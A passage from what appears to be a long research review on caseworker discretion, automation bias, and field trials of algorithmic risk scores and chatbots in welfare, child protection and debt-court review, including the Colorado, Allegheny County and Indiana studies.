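Other studies found no such disadvantage. In *Public officials' treatment of minority clients* (2020), people with Arabic-sounding or Swedish-sounding names contacted one administrator in each Swedish municipality about moving there. The study found no statistically significant discrimination, though its small sample could have missed a modest effect. Gschwind found that immigrants receiving German social assistance tended to be sanctioned less often than other recipients, especially if they had recently arrived as refugees. Gschwind used interviews, a survey and administrative records rather than an experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The finding is compatible with Hemker and Rink's result, because an office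 can give immigrants poor information about applying and still sanction them less once they receive a benefit.

### When caseworkers make exceptions

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) point out in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* that the same official can also decide similar cases differently at different times. An examiner's average rate would not reveal this inconsistency. One reason for it, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) suggest in *Budgeting Discretion*, is that officials can make only a limited number of exceptions and must decide when to use them.

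In their model, two households compete for one place in each period. The standing rule gives the place to the worse-off household, but sometimes the other household would benefit more. A caseworker has $T$ periods and may override the rule at most $K$ times. With $\tau$ periods and $k$ exceptions left, including the current period, the caseworker should make an exception if its gain $\Delta$ is positive and

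$$\Delta \geq V(\tau-1,k)-V(\tau-1,k-1)$$

$V$ is the total benefit the caseworker can expect from the remaining periods, so the right-hand side is the value of saving the exception for later.

Suppose a caseworker can make one exception to a rule over two weeks. In half of all weeks, the rule already chooses the household that would benefit most. In the other half, an exception gains 5 units of welfare. Saving the exception for the second week is worth $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$ on average, so the caseworker should use it at the first opportunity. If the gain in those weeks is instead 1 or 9 with equal probability, saving the exception is still worth 2.5 on average, but the caseworker should now pass up a gain of 1 in the first week.

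Multiplying every gain by ten would also multiply the value of waiting by ten, so the caseworker would make exceptions at the same times. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and exceptions, for a broad class of distributions. The timing depends on the shape of the distribution. Waiting makes sense if a few exceptions bring enormous gains, while using exceptions early makes sense if the gains are all fairly similar.

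The researchers compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014, when caseworkers relied on their own judgement rather than a scoring tool. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which offers more support and is scarcer. They had no written rule to follow, so the researchers inferred one by training a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict placements from 34 household characteristics. Each placement that differed from the tree's prediction counted as an exception.

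Caseworkers' exceptions to the decision tree's predictions varied with the supply of places. When about four more households had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing were 19 per cent lower. There was weaker evidence that caseworkers also sent more households to transitional housing when the tree predicted a shelter. When more households had left shelters, exceptions shifted towards shelters.

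The odds of an exception also varied with timing. They were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24 per cent lower at weekends. They were 41 per cent lower in December than in October, when the federal financial year begins. The model predicts this pattern if the gains from exceptions are fairly similar. But the data don't include those gains or any fixed limit on exceptions, and the researchers acknowledge other explanations. For example, households that wait over the weekend may be in worse shape by Monday, so more of them may need something other than the usual placement.

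When a caseworker responds to vacancies, two households with the same needs may receive different help because they arrived in different weeks. The caseworker is not necessarily being arbitrary, since an empty flat is a good reason to offer somebody housing. Such differences are harder to avoid in housing than in a benefit like Mara's, which has no fixed number of places.

### Why consistent software can be less accurate

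Consistent software can still have a high error rate. The extreme case is a program that refuses every claim. For a more realistic case, suppose that 50 of the 100 claims in Ruth and Daniel's office are valid. Ruth allows 40, all of them valid, and Daniel allows all 50 valid claims and 10 others, so each makes 10 mistakes. A program that uses only each applicant's age, diagnosis and past earnings allows 50 claims, of which 38 are valid. It always gives the same answer for the same claim, but it makes 24 mistakes, 12 of them wrongful denials.

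Consistency can improve accuracy if officials' differences are mostly random. A program that learns from thousands of past decisions can average out one examiner's bad mood and another's generosity. However, it will learn any mistakes that most examiners share. If nearly all of them underestimate depression, the program probably will too.

Facts missing from the data, such as Mara's hospital visit, may also justify some differences between decisions. Maestas and colleagues knew each applicant's type of impairment but did not have the medical records, which the examiners read and sometimes discussed with the applicant's doctor. Likewise, a caseworker in St. Louis may have learned something in conversation that the 34 characteristics did not cover.

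Random assignment gives Ruth and Daniel similar shares of applicants with such unrecorded facts, so these facts alone cannot explain the gap between their rates. But one examiner may be better at discovering them. If Daniel phones applicants' doctors and Ruth decides from the file, he may allow more claims because he has better evidence. The office could make them more consistent by forbidding the calls, but Daniel would then wrongly refuse people whose doctors could have explained why they cannot work.

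## Experiments on people who check algorithmic advice

Ruth and Daniel's office could keep its program and have an examiner check each result. Whether this leaves fewer mistakes depends on three numbers: the share $e$ of claims that the software gets wrong, the share $d$ of those errors that the examiner catches, and the share $f$ of correct results that the examiner wrongly reverses. The final error rate is

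$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

The first part counts the errors that the examiner misses, and the second counts the errors that the examiner adds.

Suppose the software gets 5 per cent of claims wrong and examiners wrongly reverse 3 per cent of its correct results. An examiner who catches 40 per cent of the software's errors raises the overall error rate to 5.85 per cent, while one who catches 70 per cent lowers it to 4.35 per cent. An auditor who only counted overrides could hardly tell these two examiners apart, since the first agrees with the software on about 95 per cent of claims and the second on about 94 per cent.

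Review reduces errors only if $d/f$ is greater than $(1-e)/e$. When the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the examiner must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong result as a correct one. The threshold is just over three times for the program in Ruth and Daniel's office, which got 24 claims in 100 wrong, and 99 times for software that errs in 1 per cent of claims. The same examiner may therefore reduce errors when checking a poor program but add them when checking a good one. The formula treats all errors alike, though, so review that adds errors may still be worthwhile, as in the example of the 1,000 sanctions.

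### A score that contradicts the evidence

Automation bias is one reason an examiner might miss errors. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for this bias. Participants played members of a school board who had to choose which of three teachers to let go after a trial year. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

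The two sources always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score had a good or mixed written assessment, while one of the others had a bad one. In the second and third experiments, the researchers also varied the lowest-scoring teacher's surname, which was either typically Dutch or El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The table gives the share of participants who followed the score and let that teacher go. The surname figures cover only participants of Dutch descent.

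| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Most people ignored the score, and neither citizens nor civil servants trusted the algorithm more than they trusted the consultants. The small differences among citizens could easily be chance, but civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants. This is good evidence against a general habit of deferring to software in this kind of task. It doesn't show that the participants were good at catching errors, because the task had no correct answer, and anyone who believed the scores were 95 per cent accurate had a decent reason to follow them.

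The second experiment found selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. The odds that citizens would let the low-scoring teacher go were 50 per cent higher if she had the Moroccan name. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 per cent lower odds to 140 per cent higher, and the result was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Most of the gap came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the score. Among them, the share who would let her go rose from 6.2 to 12.9 per cent when she had the Moroccan name, compared with a rise from 10.6 to 11.6 per cent among those who thought an algorithm had produced it. The difference between these two increases could be due to chance, but it does not support the researchers' expectation that an algorithm would make people more willing to act on a stereotype.

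Civil servants, by contrast, were more lenient towards the teacher with the Moroccan name. They took part weeks after the Dutch government fell over the childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, and a third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. But the officials may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey run by a panel with links to the government. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it had no similar group from before the scandal.

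Other research suggests that automation bias depends heavily on who is deciding and what they are deciding. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did their own kind of work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public abandoned their own answer for wrong advice from software in 9.0 per cent of trials, compared with 3.9 per cent for American military cadets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the bias seems to vary with the interface and with how accountable people are for the result.

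### Caseworkers with a chatbot

In an experiment reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), experience did little to protect benefit caseworkers from wrong advice. The 125 participants worked for non-profit organisations in Los Angeles and had four years' experience on average. They help people apply for food aid but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that state agencies commonly make. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer was yes only if the client was older or disabled.

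A control group of 31 caseworkers answered without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The suggestions were real output from language models, but the researchers chose which caseworkers would see wrong ones, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 per cent.

Thirty-five of the questions had both a correct suggestion and a plausible wrong one. Caseworkers answered 38 per cent of these questions correctly without a suggestion, 73 per cent with a correct suggestion and about 20 per cent with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where at least three-quarters of the control group's answers were right. They cut accuracy on those questions by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers gave wrong answers to questions they would probably have got right on their own.

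These caseworkers corrected about 20 per cent of the chatbot's errors and gave wrong answers to about 27 per cent of the questions for which its suggestion was correct. By the formula, a caseworker with those rates improves on the chatbot only if the chatbot is wrong more than 57 per cent of the time. This threshold is rough because most of the 35 questions were hard, and a caseworker who rejected a wrong suggestion could still choose another wrong answer.

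Over the whole test, caseworkers did much better with a chatbot than without one. The control group scored 49 per cent. Caseworkers scored 57 per cent with chatbots that were 53 to 73 per cent accurate, 73 per cent with chatbots that were 80 to 93 per cent accurate, and 76 per cent with chatbots that were at least 96 per cent accurate. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling off of scores at high chatbot accuracy an "AI underreliance plateau". Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly, compared with 22 per cent in the control group.

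Caseworkers followed too much bad advice and too little good advice because they could not tell the two apart. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They said they had followed about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and the rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots.

The chatbot greatly helps caseworkers who would otherwise answer from memory. But caseworkers caught few of its mistakes, which should worry an organisation that wants them to act as a safeguard. The models that wrote the suggestions are now old, but the researchers set the chatbots' accuracy themselves, so the results for the most accurate chatbots should remain relevant to better models.

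Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, studied a task with more room for judgement. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, officials at Colorado's unemployment agency send them questions. The researchers built a language model that suggested topics and drafted these questions. Eight officials worked on 200 old claims, using the model in some weeks and not in others. Members of the agency's quality team then compared the questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

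The tool made no clear difference to quality. It saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could be due to chance. All eight officials still found it useful, and half believed it saved them time. An agency that relied on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the tool worked.

The Colorado officials reviewed the model's drafts well. They sent a draft unchanged only 22 per cent of the time, and the quality team strongly preferred their edited versions to the unedited drafts. Magesh and colleagues see no evidence of automation bias in these results. That conclusion is reasonable for editing, but the researchers did not plant errors in the drafts, so the trial can't show how many mistakes the officials would have caught.

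### Law students checking debt cases

The closest comparison from the courts is the default judgment, which a court can grant to whoever brought the case when the other side does not respond. The reviewer is in a similar position to an official deciding whether to suspend Mara's benefit after she missed a letter. Nobody has presented her side, and the official has to spot any mistake from the file alone.

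In Los Angeles, only 6 per cent of people sued over debts respond. Court lawyers have about four minutes to check each case, and a case file is about 55 pages long. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for a company that had bought the debt. Defects should have prevented the judgment in 4 per cent of the cases, and the company should have received less in another 10 per cent.

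The researchers built an assistant that uses a language model to check seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued in time. For each requirement, it recommends an answer and quotes the supporting passages. They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave the assistant to a randomly chosen group of them. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements, a relative gain of 6.0 per cent, and about a quarter faster. Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. For example, students with the assistant accepted 82 per cent of the cases that had no minor defects, compared with 69 per cent without it. They also caught about 17 of the 18 errors that should have reduced the award, while unaided students caught 11. Of the 11 defects that should have stopped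 a judgment, students with the assistant caught nine and unaided students caught eight.

Students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes. They also accepted a few wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students had judged correctly, but they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from these errors.

### Person, software or both

On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. In some other experiments, reviewers did worse than the software. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered questions, discussed them with a language model and answered again. Their accuracy rose but remained below the model's. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people who got help with the questions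 a model was least confident about roughly matched the model.

| Task | Person alone | Software alone | Person with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food aid rules, with the best chatbots | 49% | 96–100% | 76% |
| Debt cases, date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Questions discussed with a language model | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Questions on which the model was least confident | 28% | 38% | 38% |

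Xu and colleagues also measured the most that people could add to a model's accuracy. On a broad set of questions about facts, long documents and deception, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so someone who always knew which of them to trust could have raised accuracy to about 78 per cent. Choosing between them based on how confident they were raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

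Human checking may have more potential in a welfare office. The people in these experiments had little information that the software lacked, whereas an official can telephone Mara's employer or the hospital.

### Changes that helped reviewers

Showing people where an answer comes from seems promising. Worledge and colleagues tested an assistant that gave quotations with its recommendations, and found the largest gains on requirements that made students search many pages for a fact. Students using the assistant made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 47 per cent fewer about the date of the last payment. A quotation helps here because checking a date on a known page is much quicker than finding it. But the researchers did not test an assistant without quotations, so part of the gain may come from good recommendations.

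*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) isolated the effect of citations, though on a different outcome. People rated a chatbot's false statements as less accurate when citations linked the statements to the underlying data than when they saw computer code or no explanation. Some participants who saw code thought the false statements were correct because the statements seemed to match it. Evidence that a caseworker can read, such as the relevant line of a payslip, is therefore likely to be more useful than a technical account of how the software works.

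Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the questions that the model found hardest, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. So the second answer mainly helped people accept good advice, and there is little evidence that it helped them reject bad advice.

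They also split questions into smaller parts and asked people mainly about the parts on which the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 10 to 25 points on three sets of questions that divided easily, but did not rise when the task was to detect deception. Checking Mara's income, rent and childcare costs is easy to divide in this way, but judging whether her explanation is believable may not be.

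Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that software had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the ones they flagged. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect. People sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it. An agency that requires a written reason for every override but none for an approval also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. It could remove this imbalance by asking for a short reason in both cases.

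### What the experiments leave out

The participants usually had more time than real officials. The law students had ten minutes per case instead of the court's four, and a checklist that court staff do not routinely use. In Colorado, the officials had no backlog to clear. The quality team preferred the questionnaires the officials wrote without the tool to the agency's original ones in 56 per cent of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 26 per cent. These officials may have been better than average, or may have taken more care because researchers were watching. In either case, the tool was compared with unusually good work. It might help more in a busy office, but officials there would also have less time to correct its drafts.

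None of these participants had a manager who would question them for disagreeing with the software, or a quota of cases to close. Poland's employment advisers could have looked like excellent reviewers in an experiment that gave them their usual cases but left out the managers who discouraged overrides.

Most of the experiments also lasted a few hours at most. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that people may defer more to an algorithm after a long run of good advice, and call for experiments with repeated use. People may also stop using a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles of the chatbot on which Gosciak and colleagues based their experiment. Caseworkers tended to use it less over time, so the gain in accuracy on a test may overstate the gain for clients.

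No claimant gained or lost anything from the answers. Caseworkers might check a suggestion more carefully if a family's food depended on it, or follow it more readily to avoid blame. A correct answer also helps clients only if it reaches them and changes what happens to them. Gosciak and colleagues did not measure whether more people received food aid. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran their trial in a working child protection agency, so they could count children's hospital admissions.

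## Field trials and natural experiments in welfare agencies

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A decision takes about 20 minutes on average. The teams send an investigator to roughly 30 per cent of the families, and many of the others never learn that anyone reported them.

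Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer decided at random whether a team could see a risk score for a household's children. That decision was supposed to stay the same if somebody reported the household again. The analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years. That chance was 14 per cent at a score of 15 and 48 per cent at a score of 20. Most of the score's predictive power came from the family's past contact with child protection services, which workers could already look up. The score did not use the new allegation. Workers knew this and were warned in training against deciding by the score alone. State law requires them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse, for example, even if the child has no history and a score of 1. Workers were free to ignore the score,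 but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

### Fewer injuries, by an uncertain amount

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, a strength of the trial because these records don't depend on what child protection workers decided later. Injury admissions, which include emergency room visits, were 21 per cent lower when teams had the score, at about 132 per 1,000 children instead of 166. Earlier versions of the paper reported a 29 per cent fall. In the February 2026 version, the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2 per cent to about 39 per cent, and a 95 per cent interval would include no effect (p = 0.068).

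The evidence is slightly stronger for an index that combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit, such as urgent admissions and drug-related visits. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six outcomes before they saw the results, but not a way of combining them. All six fell, and other ways of combining them gave similar results. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so families were probably not just avoiding hospitals. The share of children with extremely high scores on the index dropped from 1.5 to 0.6 per cent, which is about 20 children, but the researchers had not planned this comparison. The trial was too small to show whether fewer children entered foster care.

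The randomisation also went wrong. For the first few months, the software overwrote the status of some households, and the researchers had to drop 238 children. The attempted repair then moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with them. It also made large groups of siblings more likely to get a score if the records listed no mother, which the analysis corrects for. Assuming that those 80 children had no harmful hospital visits shrinks the fall in the index to 0.041 standard deviations (p = 0.10). The faults don't explain the result, but the evidence for it was not very strong even before accounting for them.

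Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand developed the tool, and the centre also assigned the households and supplied the scores. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, but their trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Vaithianathan's and Putnam-Hornstein's names recur in the studies below.

### How a score helped workers who didn't follow it

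Teams with the score did not investigate more families or investigate high-scoring children more often, which is surprising if the score made children safer. One possible reason is that workers had already acted on the long history that a high score mainly reflects. Thirty per cent of the children with the highest score had been investigated in the previous year.

The teams chose different children to investigate when they had the score. Among the children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the score than without it. Since the two groups started out alike, this suggests that the teams became better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found injuries on 11 per cent of the children they visited with the score, compared with 6 per cent without it.

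The meeting notes may help explain the improvement. Teams with a score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, with a similar increase for words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The improvement was concentrated in difficult cases, including those where workers expressed uncertainty in the notes. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history, which left workers more time to consider what had changed. They can't rule out the simpler possibility that seeing any number reminded workers to think about the history.

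Unlike the chatbot suggestions that Gosciak and colleagues tested, which addressed the same question as the caseworker, the Colorado score addressed a narrower question and left the team to assess the allegation. A worker who disagreed with the score usually had information that the score did not include.

### What the score would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the software decided alone, because state law would not have allowed it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened in such a group, using the children whose teams were not given a score. They compared those teams' decisions with a hypothetical rule under which the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores would be investigated.

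The table shows roughly how 100 children would divide. The numbers are illustrative, based on the finding that teams' decisions were almost unrelated to the scores.

| | The rule would investigate | The rule would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The team investigated | 9 children, with known outcomes | 21 children, assumed to be no worse off without a visit |
| The team did not investigate | 21 children, for whom the benefit of a visit is unknown | 49 children, with known outcomes |

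The outcomes are known wherever the rule and the team agree. For the 21 children whom only the team investigated, the researchers assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm. This favours the software, since some of those visits presumably protected a child. For the 21 whom only the rule would investigate, they tried a range of benefits. If a visit reduces a child's harm by $R$, the child's imagined outcome is

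$$\max(y - R,\ H_{\min})$$

where $y$ is the harm that the child actually suffered and $H_{\min}$ is the harm index of a child with none of the relevant hospital visits. The limit is necessary because an investigation can't prevent injuries that would not have happened anyway.

Children did better under teams with the score than under the hypothetical rule for any assumed benefit below one standard deviation. That is a generous assumption about the software, since one standard deviation is about twice the gap in harm between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not. But the difference was not statistically significant, so the abstract's claim that people and software together "would outperform" automation is firmer than the result. The evidence leans towards keeping the team but is not conclusive, and about 42% of the outcomes in the comparison are assumed rather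 than observed.

A second estimate tests whether the teams should have paid more attention to the highest scores. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool and about 0.1 above average when they had it. Teams with the tool had apparently identified most of the children in danger, so requiring them to investigate every child who scored 20 would have found few more. The difference between the two groups has a p-value of 0.07, so this result is also suggestive.

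Following the rule would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic children and more children from low-income families than the teams' decisions did, without clear signs of a greater reduction in harm.

All of these estimates concern a score whose designers left out the allegation, partly because the text of new reports was not on the state's servers and partly so that workers would keep using their own judgement. Software that also used the allegation might do much better alone, and language models can now process such text easily. The trial shows that people added something to this score, but not that they would add as much to a system that had the same information they did.

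### Scores in the morning but not in the afternoon

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a nearly identical model in a county in the western United States. The county began using the tool in December 2021, but a technical limitation let teams see the score only in their morning sessions. If similar reports arrive in sessions with and without the score, comparing those sessions should reveal the score's effect without randomisation.

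The abstract describes modest effects, based on about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Teams with access to the score investigated fewer low-risk reports and more often chose a less intrusive form of assessment when they did intervene. These effects weakened over time.

However, the evidence is much weaker than the number of observations suggests. The main regressions use 6,845 observations, and those in the appendix use about 22,800. According to the abstract, the study used a difference-in-differences design, which would compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived. But the paper's discussion of limitations says unreliable timestamps made this impossible, because the researchers could not tell morning from afternoon sessions throughout the period.

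The morning and afternoon sessions also differed. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of their cases and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average risk score was 11 in both sessions. Morning teams received fewer reports from medical staff and more from relatives. With all the statistical controls, the extra reduction for low-risk reports was about 7 percentage points and only marginally significant. In an appendix analysis, the clearest change was instead among high-risk reports, which teams investigated more often when the score was available. One table shows that fewer children were reported again within two years when teams used the tool, but another shows that more were.

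A smaller test within the study is easier to interpret. The screen showed each score in a colour, so two children with almost the same estimated risk could appear in orange and red. Teams were more likely to investigate the child in red. Most other colour changes made no difference, and one had the opposite effect to what the researchers expected. The way a score is presented may therefore affect decisions even when the risk barely differs, though one positive result out of several could be due to chance.

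It is also unclear why the effects faded. Recorded use of the tool rose over the same period, so workers did not simply stop opening it. They may have learned to anticipate the score, or looked at it and carried on as before, or the model may have become less accurate. Haim and Vaithianathan see a dilemma for agencies, because a score that officials may ignore can end up changing nothing, but it may need to be backed by a rule to change decisions reliably.

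### A default decision in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored reports from 1 to 20 since August 2016, the same scale as in Colorado. If the score is above 17 and there is a child aged 16 or under, the software marks the report for investigation by default, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate. In most other cases, staff are free to decide whether to investigate.

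Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, examined 79,725 reports, mainly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the agency introduced its risk-scoring tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. Afterwards, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same risk score and similar characteristics, it narrowed by about half, from 6.4 to 3.3 points.

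The gap fell most, by 6 points, among reports with scores of 18 to 20. That reduction lasted, whereas the overall gap dropped sharply when the tool was introduced and then widened again. This fits Haim and Vaithianathan's dilemma, since the lasting effect appeared where the county had attached a default decision to the score. But the county did not randomly assign the default, so the study can't separate its effect from that of the score.

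The racial gap in removals from home within three months also fell, by 1.7 percentage points, or about half, though this was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Investigators and courts decide on removals without seeing the score. The comparison group for this estimate was families reported for abuse as state law defines it. Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate all such reports, so the tool could not affect which of these families received a visit, but a general change in how investigators treated Black families should have appeared among them too.

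There was no such comparison group for the decision to investigate. The main estimate compares the years before and after August 2016, so anything else that affected Black and White families differently at that time could have contributed to the difference. Rittenhouse and colleagues looked for earlier trends and found no consistent one.

A narrower gap could mean more investigations of White families rather than fewer of Black families. This seems to have happened to some extent, because the tool apparently added high-risk White families to the pool. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether those children needed help. The researchers counted it as a mistake when staff decided not to investigate and the child then entered foster care within six months. These mistakes fell from 15.0 to 11.7 per 1,000 reports for White children and from 30.2 to 27.0 for Black children. However, more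 of the highest-risk investigations ended without a removal, so some families may have gone through an intrusive visit unnecessarily.

Removal is a weaker measure of harm than the hospital records in Colorado, because it is the outcome the tool predicts and it depends on the judgement of the same child protection system. If investigators remove Black children too readily, the measure counts some of those removals as proof that a child was in danger.

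Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose in the paper that the county paid them to build the tool and that both have interests in a company that sells data analytics. These ties are no reason to dismiss their results, but the main studies that report benefits all have some connection to the people who built the tools, so an agency should want a replication by researchers with no such connection.

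### When the displayed score was wrong

A default decision is dangerous if the software is wrong and nobody dares to overrule it. A technical fault in Allegheny County created an unplanned test of whether staff would overrule incorrect scores. For a time, the tool displayed incorrect scores for some reports, and staff did not know which ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores staff had seen with those the model should have produced.

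Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. For example, if the screen showed 19 when the correct score was 12, a worker who deferred completely to the software would have treated the report like any other 19. Staff were not just ignoring the tool, because their decisions had moved closer to the scores after it was introduced. Their departures were corrective overrides, which are decisions that depart from the software's output and undo its errors.

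This is some of the best evidence that officials can notice a machine's mistakes in real work. Unlike participants in many experiments, the staff could read the allegation and look up the records the software used to calculate the score, and they had made the same decisions without it for years. New employees who had only worked with the tool might be worse at noticing wrong scores.

The fault was also a mild test because, as Rittenhouse and colleagues point out, it affected only a small fraction of reports and the displayed score was generally close to the correct one. Even a correctly calculated score does not establish whether a child was in danger. The study shows that staff resisted errors in the calculation, but it does not show whether they would resist a model that misjudges a family while working as designed.

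In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, which also draws on interviews with workers in the same county, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the investigation rates of Black and White children. The workers' actual decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. This is compatible with the finding that the tool narrowed the gap, since staff with the tool may have treated families more equally than either staff without it or the software alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with the software alone is purely theoretical, because the tool wasn't designed to work without people. The comparison also counts investigations, not harm, so it can't show which decisions were better for the children.

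### Less favourable results across many counties

Results from two counties can't establish what such tools do elsewhere. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) used aggregate data from 121 counties. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, it found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments, and gaps between racial groups narrowed, but interventions in poor families may have increased. They also cite research by Parker and colleagues on several counties in one state, where investigations of poorer families rose in some counties and disparities fell in others.

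Agencies used the tools in these two studies after they had already decided to investigate, so the tools served a different purpose from those in Colorado and Allegheny. County totals also can't show whether an extra intervention protected a child or burdened a family needlessly. But the results on poverty match the Colorado estimate that the score alone would have sent investigators to more low-income families. A model built on past contact with public agencies has the most data on people who have had to rely on them. An agency that checked only for racial gaps could miss this difference by income.

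### Indiana without its caseworkers

Officials in all of these counties kept their jobs and gained a tool, while Indiana did something closer to the opposite. In 2006, the state hired a group of companies led by IBM to modernise how people applied for food assistance, cash aid and Medicaid. Previously, each claimant had a caseworker at a local office who knew their file. Under the new system, claimants applied online or by telephone, sent their documents to a central processing centre, and dealt with whichever call-centre worker answered.

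The state began introducing the system in October 2007, and by mid-2008 it covered about two-thirds of the state's 92 counties. The state then stopped the expansion because of the problems, and cancelled the contract in 2009. The remaining counties had kept their caseworkers. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) uses this staggered rollout to estimate the system's effect, with linked records on nearly three million recipients.

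A simple count of recipients would have been misleading, because the recession was pushing more people to claim. Suppose enrolment falls from 1,000 to 900 in an automated county but rises from 1,000 to 1,050 in a similar county that still has caseworkers. Without automation, the first county would probably also have had 1,050 recipients, so the estimated effect is a loss of 150 out of 1,050, or about 14 per cent. This estimate assumes that the two counties would otherwise have followed the same path. The staggered start helps to check this assumption, because a real effect should appear in each group of counties when that group is automated.

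One year after automation, enrolment was 15 per cent lower in food assistance, 24 per cent lower in cash aid and 4 per cent lower in Medicaid. Wu and Meyer attribute most of the difference between the programmes to how burdensome each benefit was to renew. The declines were larger in poorer counties and in those that switched first.

People who dropped out at renewal tended to be needier than other recipients, while those who failed to get onto a programme in the first place tended to be less needy. An average over both groups would have hidden this difference. The results at entry are consistent with an argument economists sometimes make for burdensome applications, that only people who really need the money will put up with them. The results at renewal are the opposite of what that argument predicts. A family that already depends on food assistance may have the least time and the worst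 telephone connection for doing what is needed to keep it.

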